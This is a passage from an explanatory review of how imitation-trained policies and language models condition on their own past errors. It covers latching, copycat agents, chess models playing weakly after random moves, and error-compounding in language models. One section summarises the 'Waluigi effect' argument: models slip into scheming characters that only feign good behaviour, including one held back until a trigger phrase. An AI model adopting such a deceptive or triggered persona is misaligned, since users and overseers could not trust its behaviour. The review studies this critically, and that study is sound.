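In the example, such a policy would still fall half the time, but it would play like an expert in half of its games, whether or not it had fallen.

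This repair has two weaknesses. Someone must first separate facts about the world from facts about the person, and recordings don't come with such labels. The repaired policy also never learns to search, because an expert with a map doesn't stop to look for the pit, and so the recordings never show an expert searching. The policy guesses where the pit is and acts with an expert's certainty, when it would do better to act like an expert who knows that the map is missing.

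A policy that treats its own moves as interventions can still change its estimate of who is playing. In chess, the opponent's moves are also evidence about the player, and the policy treats those as observations. It would therefore shift its estimate of the player towards "novice" when the opponent blundered.

### How much the demonstrators' knowledge matters

Self-delusion disappears if the policy's input reveals whatever the expert knew. Ortega's technical note *How to translate third-person into first-person?* (2024) shows that conditioning and intervening give the same predictions in that case, so a network can safely learn from recordings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that behaviour cloning may not match the expert when the expert acted on inputs the imitator lacks.

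Most cases lie in between. Ortega and colleagues argue that the error will be small when the observations are very informative about the hidden factor, and large when they are ambiguous and the agent has no way to find out more. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model whose prediction of who wrote a research paper is uncertain, and which outputs "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so once the name is part of the text, the model treats it as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and its later sentences repeat the mistake.

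One way to train a network to intervene is to let it choose its own actions and teach it, at each step, what the expert would do next. Recordings can't supply that lesson. Suppose a recording of the five-armed machine begins with a pull of arm 3, but the network picks arm 5. The rest of the recording shows what happened after arm 3, so it can't continue the network's episode. A recording that begins with arm 5 doesn't match the episode either, because the expert usually pulls the best arm. Arm 5 has a 60% probability of being the best in that recording, but only 20% in the network's own episode. More recordings don't remove this mismatch. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to intervene from recordings alone as an open problem, and Ortega's later note still calls it a grand challenge. An expert can supply the missing lesson by correcting the network while it acts, as a later section describes.

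### Latching

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested the five-armed machine across many settings in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their version, the agent is told whether it pulled the right arm, but this feedback is wrong with a fixed probability. They compared a conditioning agent, which includes the factor P(a | θ) in its update, with an otherwise identical intervening agent, which omits it. They call the conditioning agent "off-policy", because it treats every history as a demonstrator's, and the intervening agent "on-policy". Both used the exact formulas, so poor training can't explain any failure.

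After 2,000 pulls, the agent that intervened matched the expert in every setting where the feedback was at all informative. The agent that conditioned matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it whatever the feedback, so it had the right arm in only one episode out of five. This behaviour is called latching, and it happens because the demonstrators tended to repeat their own actions.

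The boundary comes from comparing two likelihood ratios. If the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best by 6. If the feedback is wrong with probability e, one piece of negative feedback divides those odds by (1 − e) / e. When 6 is larger than (1 − e) / e, negative feedback can't cancel the increase from the pull, and a wrong arm can keep its lead indefinitely. If 6 is smaller, a wrong arm's odds fall on average and the agent eventually leaves it. Averaging over all the agent's pulls, including occasional pulls of other arms, gives the same boundary.

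| How often the expert pulls the best of five arms | Odds multiplier for each pull | Latching is possible if feedback is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 60% | 6 | 14% |
| 80% | 16 | 6% |

In the version by Ortega and colleagues, the rewards are misleading 25% of the time and the expert is right 60% of the time, which puts this version well inside the region where latching is possible. A better expert makes the problem worse, because the agent then treats each of its own pulls as stronger evidence. This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that the more mistakes the expert made, the noisier the feedback could be before the conditioning agent failed.

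Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated walking robots. In one task, the robot had to run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner could see only whether it was above or below the target. In the other, the learner found out the target speed only at step 200. In both tasks, adding the last five steps to the input of a behaviour-cloned policy lowered its score. Learners that received expert corrections on their own behaviour showed no such sharp decline. Swamy and colleagues attribute the decline to latching. The evidence is limited to four training runs per method and a short history, and a simpler habit of copying could also produce the decline.

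### The copycat problem

Researchers had seen this simpler habit before. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, because it attributes the expert's actions to the wrong cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) identified the expert's previous action as a common wrong cause.

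Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A network that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts the recording correctly at every moment except when the driver sets off, so it scores well in training and on new recordings. But when the network drives, it never moves, because its own previous action was always to brake.

Wen and colleagues expect this problem when a demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can recover past actions from its input. In driving, for example, two consecutive frames are enough to show whether the driver was braking.

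They tested this on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the imitator copies itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 on the expert's actions and 0.02 on the imitator's. The more predictable an imitator's actions were compared with the expert's, the worse it tended to perform. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

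Swamy and colleagues treat the copycat problem as another name for latching, but the two can have different causes. In the bandit, an exact predictor latches because it lacks information that the expert had. At the traffic light, the network has all the information it needs, so an exact predictor would set off when the light turned green. A network that repeats its previous action instead has learned a crude approximation. Better training could fix that, but it couldn't provide the bandit agent's missing information about which arm is best.

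Copying also depends on the type of network. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Policies that output a single best estimate of the action copied their own past actions too much, as in the earlier work. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, copied too little, with actions that depended on the previous action 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did. Training these policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones brought the dependence close to the human level and tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories. In several of the tasks, demonstrators used different strategies. A policy that makes too little use of its past is likely to mix such strategies, much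 as it would if it picked a new person to imitate for every action.

### False correlation or too little data?

In 2026, several robotics groups asked why long histories still harm policies so much. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested four tasks on a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot had to scoop exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button, so it needed to remember how many handfuls it had moved. They compared a policy that saw only the current frame with one that also received past frames at regular intervals. Their method uses a vision-language model to pick out key moments, such as a completed scoop, and keeps only those.

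| Task | Current frame only | Regular history | Key moments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Swapping a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Taking apart and rebuilding a stack | 7% | 21% | 56% |
| Average success | 14% | 13% | 54% |

The regular history lowered success in two of the four tasks, even though all four required memory. In the marshmallow task, the policy sometimes made the motion of emptying its gripper when it had picked up nothing, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

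Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with length. A few hundred demonstrations contain hardly any of them. In a simulated task with a row of button presses, they trained the network to report how many buttons it had already pressed, which was what it needed to remember. Its reports became more accurate on new demonstrations, but their accuracy on the policy's own histories fell from 86% to 18%, and the policy's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count using cues that were reliable only in histories of near-perfect human play.

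More data should improve coverage, and it did for the mug task. The policy with the regular history at first got worse with extra demonstrations, but with enough of them it caught up with the policy that used key moments.

Agarwal and colleagues argued that earlier work had exaggerated the harm. They trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of data, lengths of history and types of network. In a version of the carrying task where the robot pushed a block, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, but better with 48 or 96. The type of network also mattered a great deal, and the one Torne and colleagues used failed on several tasks. Agarwal and colleagues' robot did well on their own version of the marshmallow task with a different network design, 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 observations.

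They also found that when policies with long histories failed, most failures were in handling the block. Policies that managed to move the block to the centre and back usually returned it to the correct side, so they had remembered where it came from. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one of its tasks. When a policy with past frames failed to lift a bar level, the cause was always poor control rather than poor memory. Poor memory caused half the failures in a task with drawers and all of them in a counting task.

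False correlation and too little data are therefore compatible explanations, because a network can keep relying on a misleading sign only while its training data contain too few cases where the sign fails. On one task, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories made policies better at predicting new demonstrations but worse at the task itself, the pattern Wen and colleagues had described. More data reduced the harm. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between the policies mean little, but the effect of more data appears across several tasks and agrees with the mug experiment.

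A result from Dashora and colleagues points the other way. They trained policies to move to one of two goals after seeing the correct goal once, at a random moment. Success fell as episodes grew longer, and it seemed to level off as they added demonstrations. Self-delusion would produce this ceiling if the demonstrator knew the goal from the start and moved towards it early. The network would learn to infer the goal from early movements, and would then treat its own random movements as evidence of the goal. If the demonstrator didn't know the goal in advance, the ceiling needs another explanation, such as the network being poor at finding one important moment in a long history.

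The way the harm changes with more data therefore helps identify its cause. Copying should fade as the recordings cover more situations, as it did in P2P with larger networks and more play, but self-delusion should remain because none of the recordings contain the missing fact.

Policies trained from game video could suffer from both copying and self-delusion. Their datasets are far larger than those of the robot studies, which should reduce copying. Self-delusion is still a risk because players often act on things that the policy can't see, such as advice from a friend or a map on a second screen. No study covered here has measured self-delusion in such a policy. A longer history would remove part of the risk. For example, if the player passed a chest half a minute ago, a policy with a ten-second memory has no record of it, but one with a memory of several minutes does.

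## How can early mistakes lock the agent into playing like a novice?

When a policy blunders, the blunder becomes part of its history and is evidence that the player is a novice. The policy then gives more weight to what novices would do next, which makes another blunder more likely. A second blunder would strengthen the evidence further.

This loop can occur even in a policy that predicts its data exactly. When such a policy samples its own moves, it plays like a novice only as often as novices occur in the data. In the running example, where experts blunder on 2% of moves and novices on 20%, novices played half the games in the data, so the policy plays like a novice in half of its own. Training rewards this behaviour, even if a designer dislikes it. The policy plays like a novice more often than that only if it makes additional errors that don't reflect any demonstrator's skill.

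### Where the extra errors come from

Some early mistakes come from the network itself. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves. If 25 of them are bad and the network gives each one 0.2 percentage points too much probability, the policy plays a bad move 5 percentage points too often. Each error is small, so the network can still predict people's moves well.

Control delay has a similar effect in a video game. If the network takes a tenth of a second to choose a key, the character jumps late even when the choice is right, and in the recordings late jumps came mostly from novices. Errors can also come from random actions, which designers sometimes add so that the agent explores, or from missing information, as with the unmarked pit in the previous section. An agent may also start from a strange position that it did nothing to create.

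Even a good move can start the loop. Douglas and colleagues consider data in which a rare, excellent strategy and a common, poor one begin with the same action, so that action is mostly evidence of the poor strategy. For example, a strong player may have prepared an early queen move that beginners play far more often. A policy that makes this move will raise its estimate that a beginner is playing.

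### How many extra errors it takes

In the running example, a blunder multiplies the odds of "novice" by 10, and a clean move divides them by 1.225. On a logarithmic scale, a blunder adds ln 10 = 2.303 and a clean move subtracts ln 1.225 = 0.203. If a share b of the policy's moves are blunders, the average change per move is

2.303 × b − 0.203 × (1 − b)

This is zero when b = 0.203 / (2.303 + 0.203), or about 8.1%. Below that rate the history looks more and more like an expert's, and above it like a novice's.

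Suppose the policy is almost certain that it is continuing an expert's game, but slips turn 5% of its good moves into blunders. It then blunders on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9% of its moves, which is still below the threshold. If slips spoil 7% of its good moves, the rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.9%, which is above the threshold, so the posterior drifts towards "novice". As it drifts, the policy also starts to choose blunders that it would not have chosen as an expert.

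| Good moves that slips turn into blunders | Blunder rate in the expert role | Typical change per move in the odds of "novice" | Blunder rate in the novice role |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Down 14% | 20% |
| 5% | 6.9% | Down 3% | 24% |
| 7% | 8.9% | Up 2% | 26% |

A small increase in slips can therefore more than triple the long-run blunder rate. Swamy and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary between success and failure in latching.

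The agent with 5% slips stays in the expert role on average, but it can easily lose that role. If it assigns a 1% probability to the player being a novice, one blunder raises that to 9%, and a second soon afterwards raises it to about 50%.

Slips do even more damage when the policy starts undecided, as it does at the beginning of a game. We calculated their effect by summing over every possible sequence of blunders and clean moves in a 40-move game, starting from even odds. Without slips, "novice" is the more likely explanation of the history at the end of 49% of games. With a 5% slip rate, this rises to about 80%. It would be about 65% if slips did not affect the policy's later choices, so the feedback loop accounts for roughly half of the increase.

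The 8.1% threshold assumes that there are only two types of player. Real players have many levels of skill, and in that case there may be no safe rate of slips. The policy estimates its level from its record so far, plays at that level, slips a little more often than such a player would, and so lowers its estimate. The decline slows as the record grows, because each new move changes the record less. If the estimate follows the share of clean moves so far, a slip rate of 5% would lower that share from 98% after 50 moves to about 78% after 5,000. This would hardly matter in one game of chess, but a policy that acts 20 times a second makes 5,000 decisions in about four minutes.

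### A chess model after 20 random moves

Karvonen ran the most direct experiment on this problem, using the two chess models from the skill-probe study. Each model played 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish level 0, the engine's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. The games began either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. A win counted as one point and a draw as half.

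Karvonen also tried to change how well the models played. For each model, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and took the difference as a "high skill" vector. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model act as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
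|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Starting games with 20 random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the vector raised it to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the vector added only 2.7 percentage points. Karvonen suggests that after the random moves the model predicts the moves of weak players, and that the vector restores much of the ability the model wasn't using. His skill probe supports this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

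If this is right, the model's inference was reasonable. Somebody who plays random moves is a very weak player and will probably make more weak moves. The prediction does harm only because the model, a much stronger player, takes over at that point.

### Lost positions, unfamiliar positions or weak players?

Lost positions alone can't explain the model's 16.7% score, although random moves must produce some. Random moves favour either side about equally often, so the model would have scored about 50% if every opening had already decided the game. With the vector, it scored 43.2% from the same kind of openings, so many of them were still playable.

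A more serious rival explanation is that the network may play badly simply because it has seen no similar positions in training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move from the current board alone. This network is a useful comparison because it had no novices to imitate and no history from which to infer one.

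The model still played worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. In a tournament against five Stockfish levels, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary test positions, but in only about 30% of positions with extra pieces, such as a third white queen. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, it agreed only 2% of the time, although 90% of its moves were legal. Unfamiliar positions alone can therefore lead to play that looks like a novice's.

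Converting scores to Elo differences allows a rough comparison of the two effects. Karvonen's larger model was about 144 points stronger than its opponent from the normal start and 279 points weaker after random moves, a fall of 423 points. When the vector was added in both conditions, the fall was about 214 points. In the tournament by Mészáros and colleagues, the network's advantage over Stockfish level 0 was about 224 points smaller in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

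These figures are consistent with unfamiliar positions causing about half of Karvonen's effect and inferred weakness causing the rest. But the match may be a coincidence, because the networks differ in size and training, and 20 random moves probably produce a stranger position than ten moves of Stockfish play from a Chess960 start. Mészáros and colleagues also use their tournament ratings only to rank the players. On Lichess, their network had almost the same rating in both variants, 1550 and 1571, perhaps because people also rely on memorised patterns and play Chess960 less well.

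The vector's success supports the explanation that the network is imitating weak players, since adding the vector doesn't change the board. But strong players' games probably also contain tidier positions than weak players' games, so the vector may partly signal that the game is normal. Karvonen doesn't report a test with a random vector of the same size, which would show whether any disturbance of the activations helps.

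*Playing Dumb* includes a control of this kind for Maia-2, a network that receives the player's rating as an input. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting and finds the best move at its highest. In the lowest rating band, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore unlikely to produce a gain as large as Karvonen's, though the result doesn't show what his vector contained.

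The same study supports a premise of lock-in, that a network playing as a novice still has ability it isn't using. Probes could read 172 chess concepts from Maia-2's activations with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining it only on activations from the highest skill setting still raised the share to 80.0%. Maia-2 evidently detects many threats that it doesn't act on when its input describes a weak player.

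Karvonen's 99.4% probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe was trained on ordinary games between people and had to classify every game as either high or low skill. It would probably classify openings full of undefended pieces as low skill whether or not the model used this information to choose its moves.

The evidence makes it likely that inferred weakness explains a good part of the fall in Karvonen's experiment, but exactly how much is uncertain. The experiment shows that a bad history can lead to weak play, but it doesn't test the full loop, because the model didn't make the random moves itself and Karvonen didn't measure whether its play kept getting worse.

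### Experiments that would decide

Chess allows a better test because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A researcher could give a policy two histories that end in the same position, one in which both players make sensible moves and one in which they also waste time by moving knights out and back again. If the policy plays worse after the second history, the reason can't be that the position is lost or unfamiliar. The aimless history would be unusual, so the test also needs a third history with moves that are equally rare but strong.

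Another option is to train an identical network only on games by strong players. This network would have no novices to imitate, so if its performance fell just as much after 20 random moves, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the result.

To test the whole loop, a researcher could force one blunder early in a normal game and let the policy play on. A player who has lost a piece faces harder decisions and may blunder more for that reason alone, so the researcher would need to compare the policy's later moves with those it makes in the same positions after a history without the blunder. None of the work covered here makes this comparison or repeats Karvonen's experiment with random openings.

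### Is the novice role a trap?

A blunder is much stronger evidence that a player is a novice than a clean move is that the player is an expert. This suggests that a policy can start playing like a novice after a single blunder and then take a long time to stop.

For an exact predictor, the asymmetry doesn't create a trap, because blunders are rare enough to offset their greater weight. Starting from even odds, a policy that opens with a blunder then plays twelve clean moves in a row in 13% of games, and those twelve moves are enough to cancel the blunder.

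Slips upset this balance because they only add blunders. If the agent slips on 5% of its moves, the chance of those twelve clean moves falls from 13% to 7%. Lucky clean moves can't make up for this, because each one is such weak evidence of skill.

The agent may still recover from early mistakes. Some people start badly and then improve, perhaps because they are learning the game or warming up. A policy trained on enough of these episodes would give some probability to better play after a bad start, so it would sometimes improve too.

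### The Waluigi effect

A much-discussed forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), makes a similar argument about the characters that language models play. Luigi is a hero of Nintendo's Mario games, and Waluigi is his scheming counterpart. In the post, a "luigi" is a character who has the trait the developer wants, such as politeness, and a "waluigi" only pretends to have it.

According to the post, one rude reply practically rules out the polite character, who is always polite, but the rude character is polite some of the time, so a polite reply doesn't rule it out. The post therefore conjectures that waluigis are attractor states, so that a long enough conversation will end with one. As evidence, it cites conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

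Commenters found a mistake in the probabilities. Suppose a luigi always writes A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and both start at 50%. Each A then doubles the odds that the luigi is writing. The chance that a B ever appears approaches the waluigi's original share of 50% but never exceeds it, which matches the earlier result for novices and experts. The post's author replied that the commenter might be right about the maths, and later said that the change to a waluigi isn't inevitable.

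The author also suggested a waluigi that behaves perfectly until a particular phrase triggers it, in which case good behaviour would be no evidence against it. This doesn't apply to skill, because novices can't hold back their blunders until a trigger appears, so each clean move is slight evidence that the player is an expert.

Other commenters questioned the evidence. Fiction also has gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so one rude reply shouldn't lock a model trained on it into playing a rude character. One commenter thought poor training could explain Bing's behaviour, and another suspected that people had picked out the striking examples.

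A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), criticises the claim that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. It argues that many traits have no single opposite, and that the claim should fail for simple traits such as kindness, which the model already knows. It doesn't address the argument about attractor states, so its objections don't count against novice lock-in.

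### What a short memory does to recovery

Several commenters thought the original conjecture could still hold if the model's memory were limited. Suppose the model sees only its last ten outputs, and a waluigi that has written one B writes B forever. After ten As, the probability of the waluigi is 1/1025. It can't fall any further because older As drop out of memory, so the model eventually writes a B, and from then on it writes only Bs.

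A policy that imitates novices doesn't get stuck in this way, because novices play clean moves 80% of the time and the blunder can also drop out of memory. Suppose the policy in the running example uses only its last five moves. Once it has played five clean moves after a blunder, its estimated probability that the player is a novice falls to 27%. If it used the whole game, and the blunder was its first move, the estimate would still be 78%. Even with a 5% slip rate, the five-move policy has a 31% chance of playing those five clean moves after an isolated blunder.

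The disadvantage is that 27% is also the lowest estimate this policy can reach. However well it has played, it chooses a blunder on 6.8% of its moves, more than three times the expert's rate. Without slips, it blunders on 11% of its moves overall, the same as the average demonstrator. But its better and worse play comes in short spells instead of lasting whole games.

A short memory helps less when the mistake has lasting effects, such as a missing knight or a poor inventory. The policy then sees evidence of a novice in every new observation, even if it has played well since.

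## Do language models make more errors after seeing their own?

Karvonen's chess models played worse after random moves that they hadn't chosen. Researchers have run many more experiments of this kind on language models, which first learn to predict text written by a huge number of authors.

If a model makes more errors after seeing its own, it may have inferred that a weak author is writing, as in novice lock-in. It may instead be copying a pattern in the text, whoever wrote it, or building on earlier statements that it treats as correct.

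### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task whose individual steps most models almost always get right. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports only the new total.

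The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the task went on. A model with a constant error rate would have to fail on about 4.5% of turns to do as badly as Qwen3-32B.

The growing length of the input could explain this rise. To test that, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy had to come from length. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy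 at turn 100, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

They suggest that making models larger doesn't help because larger models are better at continuing whatever is in their input. The ability that lets a model learn a task from correct examples also leads it to continue incorrect ones. They describe the result as a drift towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the idea of a weak author.

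The scoring rules out carried-over mistakes as the explanation, because a turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. The model may still be copying the pattern of errors, since after dozens of totals that don't follow from the words, another such total is a natural continuation. The history contains only one level of skill, so this experiment can't show whether the model has inferred a weak author or learned a bad pattern.

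Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning, which trained these models to reason, may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of the likeliest continuation.
- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work on each new turn independently. Its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

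Gemma 3 models still did worse after histories with errors when prompted to reason step by step, though their input also contained the flawed reasoning from earlier turns. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped Gemma 3 12B considerably. This fits the second explanation, but a shorter input would also reduce the ordinary effect of length.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weak, because an agent that sticks to a bad plan would look much the same.

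### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning gave much less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems first with no extra material, then with one or two wrong solutions to the same problem in its input. The prompt told the model to check each supplied solution before writing its own, and allowed it to reuse sound ideas.

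The drafts came from the three best open models on each task, so the drafts a model received often contained another model's errors instead of its own. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these three models solved only some of the time.

| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
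| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Game of 24 | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

The AIME is a mathematics contest for American school students, and only 13 problems from the 2025 contest passed the filter. The Game of 24 results are more reliable because they cover 653 puzzles. Cheng and colleagues put the typical drop at 10 to 20%. The strongest commercial models usually lost only a few points, and on one contest a few of the weaker models did slightly better with wrong drafts.

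In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the prompt no longer allowed the model to reuse ideas. This suggests copying, because a model that had only inferred a weak author would make more mistakes, but they wouldn't need to resemble the mistake in the draft.

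Some of the loss probably comes from the model accepting the draft as correct. When the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong, Qwen3-32B's score on the Game of 24 rose from 43.4% to 60.5%, about halfway back to its score without a draft. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, the same model scored higher with a draft and the warning (80.5%) than with no draft (70.6%), probably because the warning ruled out one of the four options. But GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% on AIME 2024 with or without the warning, compared with 51.9% when it saw no draft.

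Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these, NVIDIA's Nemotron models often did at least as well as they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024, even though this selection favours attempts that were going well. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, similarly found that models working on simple artificial tasks often repeated their own errors after catching them.

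Attempts to fix this were only partly successful. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error in a draft. With one wrong draft, its AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft, and its AIME 2025 score rose by only 2 points. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts. Having a model filter the drafts before using them also helped, but didn't always restore full performance.

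One of their tests comes close to the full loop of novice lock-in. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its latest answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. In contrast, a majority vote among its independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

### Why both results can hold

Both studies tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, so the choice of model can't explain why errors did no harm in one and a lot in the other. But the errors were very different. In the running-sum study, they were bare numbers from earlier turns, with no method to copy. In the other study, the model was given a wrong draft containing a whole line of reasoning about the problem at hand, and the prompt made the model read it closely.

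The tasks also differed in difficulty, which matters a great deal according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu took correct reasoning written by a model, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the changed step led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers, the rate was 16 times higher on multi-step arithmetic than on school word problems. When a problem is easy for a model, it can usually reach the answer despite a wrong step. Errors also led to wrong answers less often in a model trained to reason.

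In the running sum, the Qwen3 models had two protections against the effect of their own errors, an easy task and training in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues removed the first by choosing problems that strong models often fail.

We still don't know how much of the difference comes from difficulty and how much from the kind of error. One way to find out would be to show a reasoning model wrong solutions to some hard problems, then test it on a new problem. If its score fell, the cause would have to be more general than a bad method for that problem.

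### The same wrong answer again

Using ten models and ten tasks, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pigeonholing* what happens when a user keeps asking the same question and the model appears to have given the same wrong answer each time. On problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% after such answers. On six multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five.

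The kind of error the models made is more informative. Nam and colleagues used difficult science questions with four options each, and put a randomly chosen wrong option for each question into the history. If a model's later errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of those errors would match the planted one.

| Model | After 2 wrong answers | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
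| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

The figures are the share of each model's errors that repeated the planted answer. They are strong evidence of copying, since a model that had only inferred a weak author would have no particular reason to choose that randomly selected option. Models copied correct answers too. For three programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts. When the history contained the same working program five times, it wrote only one program for each problem.

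A model might also repeat its answer because it treats the answer as correct. We would then expect it to resist the planted errors best on questions it reliably gets right. But Nam and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's original accuracy on a question and its accuracy after them.

An older paper, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), also found copying. It gave the language model GPT-J examples of a classification task with the labels consistently swapped. Instead of guessing at random, GPT-J chose the swapped labels twice as often after 40 examples as at the start. Reading the answer from an earlier layer gave better results than running the whole network, so the later layers had apparently replaced better answers with worse ones.

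Models that fail after seeing a wrong answer don't always copy it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence they needed, along with a wrong earlier answer. When the earlier answer was worded confidently, a Nemotron model's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. In another comparison, after a turn that insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss failed 67 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly with no earlier answer. It declined to answer 34, adopted the wrong answer on 19, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and produced no single answer on 2. Only the 12 different wrong answers look like the work of a less skilled author, and some of those could be due to chance.

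Models are also worse at correcting errors in their own text than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors both ways and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. As *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes, that figure comes from 14 open models without training in reasoning. The models rarely wrote words such as "wait" after their own errors, and *Self-Correction Bench* links this to a lack of such corrections in their training data. If so, the models may be imitating writers who don't correct themselves in finished text, and may not be treating their own statements as especially reliable.

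### Does an answer affect a different question?

In most of these experiments, the model could repeat something from its history. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made this harder by asking two different questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The study covered 3,600 ordered pairs of questions and 22 open models, and changed only whether the first answer was yes or no. In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of answering yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In the other, a very small model, the change was 71 points.

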